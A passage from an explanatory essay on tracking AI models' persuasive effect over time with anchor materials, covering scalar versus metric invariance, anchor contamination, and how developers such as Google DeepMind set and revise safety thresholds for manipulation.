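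The estimate also assumes that the change in the audience lowered both models' scores by the same number of points. The audience might instead respond to everything 70% as strongly as before, which would also take the old model from 10 points to 7. In that case, the new model would have scored about 15.7 points in year one (11 / 0.7). Psychologists would call the equal drop a failure of scalar invariance and the proportional one a failure of metric invariance. A single anchor can't distinguish the two, but a second, weaker anchor could. An anchor that scored 4 points in year one would score 1 in year three if every score had dropped by 3 points, and 2.8 if every effect had shrunk to 70% of its earlier size.

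### How anchors fail

An anchor can lose points because people have become familiar with its arguments. If the old model's best arguments have spread online, volunteers in year three may already know them, while the new model's arguments are still unfamiliar. Suppose the audience has become only 1 point harder to persuade in general, and the old model lost the other 2 points through familiarity. The new model would then have scored 12 in year one, not 14.

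Anchor material can also become dated. Text from a 2024 model might cite old prices in an argument about the minimum wage, or use a style that people have since learned to associate with chatbots. Updating the facts would make the material more relevant, but it would no longer be the same anchor. Topics that change slowly are a better choice, though they may be less useful for studying elections.

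Several anchors make these problems easier to spot. A developer could keep an old model, some AI-written messages and some messages written by people, and ask volunteers whether they had seen the arguments before. If scores fell only for the old AI material, people might have tired of its style. If scores fell by about the same amount for everything, a general change in the audience would be more likely. Developers should keep some anchors secret, because published material can reach later volunteers and the training data of new models. They can add new anchors as old ones become less useful, as long as at least one test includes both.

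Outside researchers would need the developers' help with much of this. They can store messages themselves, but they can't retest a commercial model after the company withdraws it. They could use an open-weight model instead, since anyone can keep a copy.

### Safety thresholds and falling scores

Suppose the developer in the example requires extra safeguards for any model with a persuasive effect above 12 points. The new model scores 11 with the current audience, but would have scored about 14 with the original audience.

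The developer should use the higher figure until it has evidence that the audience's increased wariness is lasting and extends to the people most at risk. There is a case for the lower figure, because a threshold is meant to prevent harm and people who are harder to persuade are at less risk. But the volunteers may be warier than many of the people the model will reach, including those who seldom use chatbots or live in countries where AI arrived later. Wariness could also fade, or fail to carry over to a new topic. Using the higher figure could impose unnecessary safeguards on some models, especially as the margin of error around 14 includes values below 12, but the developer can reduce that uncertainty by testing more people.

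A lower score is a stronger reason to relax safeguards if the new model also does worse than the old one in the same test. Even then, the developer has to check that the new model performed as well as it can. A single-prompt test can underestimate a model, as GPT-5's results in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le suggest. Refusals can also lower a score, which is a good reason to test a version without safeguards, as Anthropic did.

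A company should also be careful about changing its thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when a threshold turns out to be too cautious. But if a company raises or lowers thresholds as audiences change, outsiders will need the old thresholds and the anchor results to tell whether models have become safer.

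For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends the lowest security level it uses for critical capabilities, partly because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. A company would be counting people's growing wariness twice if that wariness had already lowered a model's score and the company also cited it as a reason for lighter safeguards.
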